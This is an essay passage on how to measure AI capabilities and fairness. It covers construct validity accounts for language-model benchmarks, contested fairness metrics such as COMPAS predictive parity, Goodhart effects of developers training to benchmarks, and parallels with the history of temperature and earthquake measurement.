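The causal account is hard to apply to broad abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that researchers studying the insides of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and haven't found one for reasoning as a whole. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, raises a similar problem for emotions. A model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that can be threatened, and nobody has established that current models have either. Consistent answers to the rest of the questionnaire wouldn't settle what the score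 refers to.

AI researchers can disable part of a model and see which scores fall, an experiment they couldn't ethically perform on a person. The causal account may therefore become easier to satisfy for AI than for people.

Group measures of fairness, such as predictive parity, depend on both the system and the population, so an evaluator can't determine them by examining the system alone. If a county with a different base rate of reoffending adopted COMPAS, the tool's positive predictive value could change even if the tool stayed the same.

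The inferential account fits such cases better because it starts from a particular use. Freiesleben objects that the account does little to clarify what a construct such as reasoning means, and notes that Kane thought theoretical constructs typically require a nomological network. Messick also described the consequences of testing as part of a construct's nomological network. The accounts therefore overlap more than they appear to in the table, and differ mainly over which evidence is essential.

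### Borrowing a map of human abilities

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account is the best one for today's language models. It doesn't require proof that a model contains a reasoning ability, and it gives evaluators more guidance than the inferential account. Large networks are also more practical for AI, since it is much easier to give one model dozens of tests than to do the same with a person. The procedure has four steps:

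1. State which tasks make up the capability and how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Design a benchmark for each task and check its validity.
3. Combine the task scores into capability scores and see whether they correlate as the network predicts.
4. If they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben suggests starting the network with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's test results. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is one of the broad abilities, and its tasks include solving syllogisms and continuing sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, so a reasoning benchmark should correlate with a memory benchmark. In Freiesleben's example, the reasoning benchmark should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

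The reason for using a human theory is that people who hear that a model can reason will expect it to have the other abilities that accompany reasoning in people. That is a good reason to test whether the human pattern holds for AI. Freiesleben accepts that it may not, but recommends that when results conflict with the theory, evaluators should often doubt the benchmarks first. This is risky because an evaluator who kept replacing benchmarks until the scores matched the human pattern would make the models look human whatever they were like. Discarding every question that doesn't fit the Rasch model is the same mistake.

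This could soon happen with the prediction about emotional intelligence. Almost all tests of language models correlate positively, so a positive correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence might mean that a benchmark is bad, that the human theory doesn't apply, or just that the sample included both very small and very large models. The evaluator needs to choose the population of models before deciding what to revise.

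Freiesleben also cites studies suggesting that some models are extremely good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, and treats this as a conflict with the theory. But a correlation across a population allows exceptions. If the correlation is 0.5 and scores are normally distributed, systems two standard deviations above average in reasoning will be about one standard deviation above average in memory on average, but roughly 1 in 100 of them will still be at least one standard deviation below the memory average. A single model with this uneven profile is therefore weak evidence against the network, though a large share of such models would be strong evidence.

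Lin reports that the correlations can shift between models, prompts and answer formats. In one experiment on moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Lin recommends developing *computational analogues*, constructs that play the same theoretical role as human ones but allow for different mechanisms. That seems a better long-term aim than keeping the human definitions, though the human network is still a useful first hypothesis.

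Psychologists don't often meet the standard that Freiesleben proposes for AI. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### When people disagree about what fairness is

A nomological network requires at least provisional agreement about what a construct means. Some people conclude that fairness can't be measured because it is essentially contested. If "fair" has several incompatible meanings, no single number can capture them all, as the dispute over COMPAS seemed to show.

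Jacobs and Wallach draw a more limited conclusion. They distinguish disagreements about how to measure one understanding of fairness from disagreements between different understandings. Suppose a city decides that a fair benefits system should reject the same share of eligible applicants in every district. Officials might disagree about how to identify eligible applicants, and better evidence could help them. Whether fairness requires equal rejection rates is a question of values. But once the city has adopted that understanding, it can measure how closely the system meets it.

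The city can then say that wrongful rejection rates differ by two points, but not simply that the system is fair. Jacobs points out that people who hear the word "fair" may expect equal treatment, equitable treatment, justice or dignity. Calling a system fair under a narrow definition can make matters worse by letting officials dismiss complaints about unequal results.

An overall ranking is also harder to defend. Suppose two systems have these gaps between groups.

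| | Gap in error rates | Gap in predictive value | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 2 points | 9 points | 5.5 points |
| System Q | 6 points | 3 points | 4.5 points |

Each system is fairer under one understanding of fairness. The average favours Q only because it gives the two gaps equal weight, which is a judgement about fairness. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. For example, a third system with gaps of 8 and 12 points would be worse than both P and Q on either measure. But even a serious bias, such as the one in the hospital software, may not show up on every measure.

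Capability can be contested too. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but which an American teachers' organisation included in the broader construct of "mathematical power". A model that finds correct proofs but explains them badly would do well on mathematical knowledge and less well on mathematical power. Evaluators can report both scores and let users choose. A court cannot do the same with fairness, because it has to choose one set of cut-offs for its risk tool and apply them to everyone.

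### Can any set of tests stand for general ability?

In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four co-authors objected to claims about general capability in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street children's book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but whose rooms hold rather arbitrary collections. They compared this museum to influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, for image recognition, and GLUE, for language understanding. They argued that a dataset can't represent vision or language understanding in general, even with more tasks added, because it is finite and somebody assembled it in a particular context. They recommended testing systems for specific, clearly defined purposes.

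Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't make it a measure of general ability. Pollsters can generalise from 1,000 people because they know which population they want to describe and can sample from it at random. Benchmark designers can't do this because nobody has a list of all possible intellectual tasks, or an agreed view of how often each should appear. The margin of error on a benchmark therefore applies to similar questions from the same source, not to ability in general.

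Factor analyses have found that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which would make the choice of tests matter less. This is the best reply to the objection that capability scores depend on which tests are chosen.

The correlation between two tests depends on which systems the evaluator compares. Suppose it is 0.8 across a wide range of systems. Among systems whose scores on the first test vary half as much, it would fall to about 0.55, if the relationship between the tests is otherwise the same. Among systems whose scores vary a quarter as much, it would be about 0.32. Someone choosing between the leading models is comparing systems with a similarly narrow range of scores, and can infer much less from the general factor than a graph of all models would suggest.

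The choice of tests also matters, because designers favour tasks with easily checked answers and tend to avoid those that every current model passes or fails. Correlations between the remaining tasks can't show how models would do on the excluded tasks. The common factor can also appear in tests meant to measure something else. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, so developers could present an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

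A correlation also doesn't show how well any system performs. For example, the same models could lead in both software and visual computer use but have far shorter time horizons for visual computer use. Correlated scores therefore support the claim that one model is probably better than another on a range of tasks, but not the claim that the better model can do any particular task outside the tests.

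Language models can now do a much wider range of tasks than the systems Raji and her co-authors wrote about. This makes some kind of general ability more plausible, but it doesn't provide a list of tasks from which to draw a representative sample.

### Measures that change what they measure

The effects of measuring AI are harder to correct for than those of putting a thermometer in tea, which cools the tea slightly, because developers and institutions respond to the numbers. Jacobs connects several versions of this problem: Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target; Campbell's law, which is much the same idea; and *washback*, education researchers' term for a test leading teachers to teach to it.

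AI developers have strong reasons to try to influence their benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. They also expect benchmarks to be important in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. A developer might therefore want a high score to impress customers and a low one to avoid extra regulation.

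Benchmark scores can become misleading even without leaked questions or cheating. Suppose a capability consists of 100 skills, a benchmark tests 20 of them, and a model scores 50 per cent on every skill. Its developer then trains it on the 20 tested skills, raising its score on them to 90 per cent while the others stay at 50. The benchmark score rises by 40 points, which is accurate for the tested skills, but the average over all 100 rises by only 8. The training has made the tested skills unrepresentative of the rest.

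Fairness metrics have a similar weakness. If a system's false positive rates are 40 per cent for one group and 20 per cent for another, a developer could close the gap by raising the second rate to 40 per cent. This would satisfy the metric, but it would help nobody and harm members of the second group.

Institutions can also make a measure appear more accurate than it is. Jacobs mentions online services that refuse an account to anyone who doesn't choose one of two genders. Every user then fits the categories because the service has excluded the people who don't. Similarly, if police patrol an area more heavily because a tool rates its residents as high-risk, they may record more arrests there, which would seem to confirm the ratings.

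Measurement is still possible despite these problems, but a measure may need regular replacement. Evaluators can write new questions and test skills that developers haven't targeted. They can also keep questions private, although outsiders then can't check the answer keys for errors. If evaluators publish each group's error rate alongside the gap between groups, readers can see whether a developer narrowed the gap by raising one group's error rate.

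Sometimes people measure something in order to change it. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in hospital software and then helped reduce it. Messick likewise wanted evidence about the good consequences of testing as well as the bad.

### Does the history of temperature offer hope?

Temperature once looked unmeasurable for similar reasons. As the philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a scientist who wants to check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter needs a thermometer that already works. Scientists solved this problem gradually. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when the air inside them had different densities,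 so he preferred air. Better instruments helped physicists develop better theories of heat, which they used to improve the instruments.

Larroulet Philippi explains that no single test proved that temperature was a quantity. Scientists built up the case by controlling disturbances such as air pressure and by using their measurements to make successful predictions. Optimists think that psychology could develop in the same way. Michell replies that success in measuring temperature doesn't show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity. The history shows that early failure needn't be permanent, but it doesn't show that other attributes will turn out to be quantities.

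Larroulet Philippi considers earthquakes a closer parallel to human attributes, because they are complex and difficult to experiment on. Early earthquake scales combined effects as different as public panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935, Charles Richter instead based an earthquake's magnitude on the largest movement recorded by a particular kind of seismometer, corrected for distance. He used only data from Southern California, to limit differences in geology. His definition could be tested in two ways:

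- Stations in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude.
- If one earthquake produces a movement ten times as large as another at 100 kilometres, the ratio should also be ten at 200 kilometres.

Later attempts to extend the scale beyond California exposed faults in it and led to more robust measures.

Narrow AI capabilities seem well suited to this approach. An evaluator can vary the number of steps in an arithmetic problem and check whether the ratio between two systems' odds of success stays the same. The two invented systems scored 95 and 80 per cent on one-step problems but 1 and 40 per cent on 16-step problems. Their odds ratio would go from almost 5 to 1 in favour of the first to 66 to 1 in favour of the second, so one number couldn't describe the difference between them. METR's time horizons did better on a similar test, in which METR gave every model's curve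 the same slope. AI researchers can also repeat their tests and alter the systems, which Richter couldn't do with earthquakes.

The analogy with temperature is weaker for general capability. AI developers gain from higher scores, so they have an incentive to train systems to look more capable, a problem that physicists measuring temperature did not face. New models also appear so often that the relationship between a test and an ability may change before researchers have understood it. Finally, researchers may have to divide general capability into several properties instead of measuring it with a single number, much as physicists had to separate temperature from heat, which many people had treated as the same thing.

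For fairness, the analogy applies to the facts on which a metric depends. Chronic conditions were a better indicator of medical need than costs, and researchers could find a better one still. But Regnault's method can't settle which rates a court ought to equalise. When two thermometers in the same water give different readings, at least one is wrong, but people who disagree about whether a risk tool is fair may agree on every fact about it.
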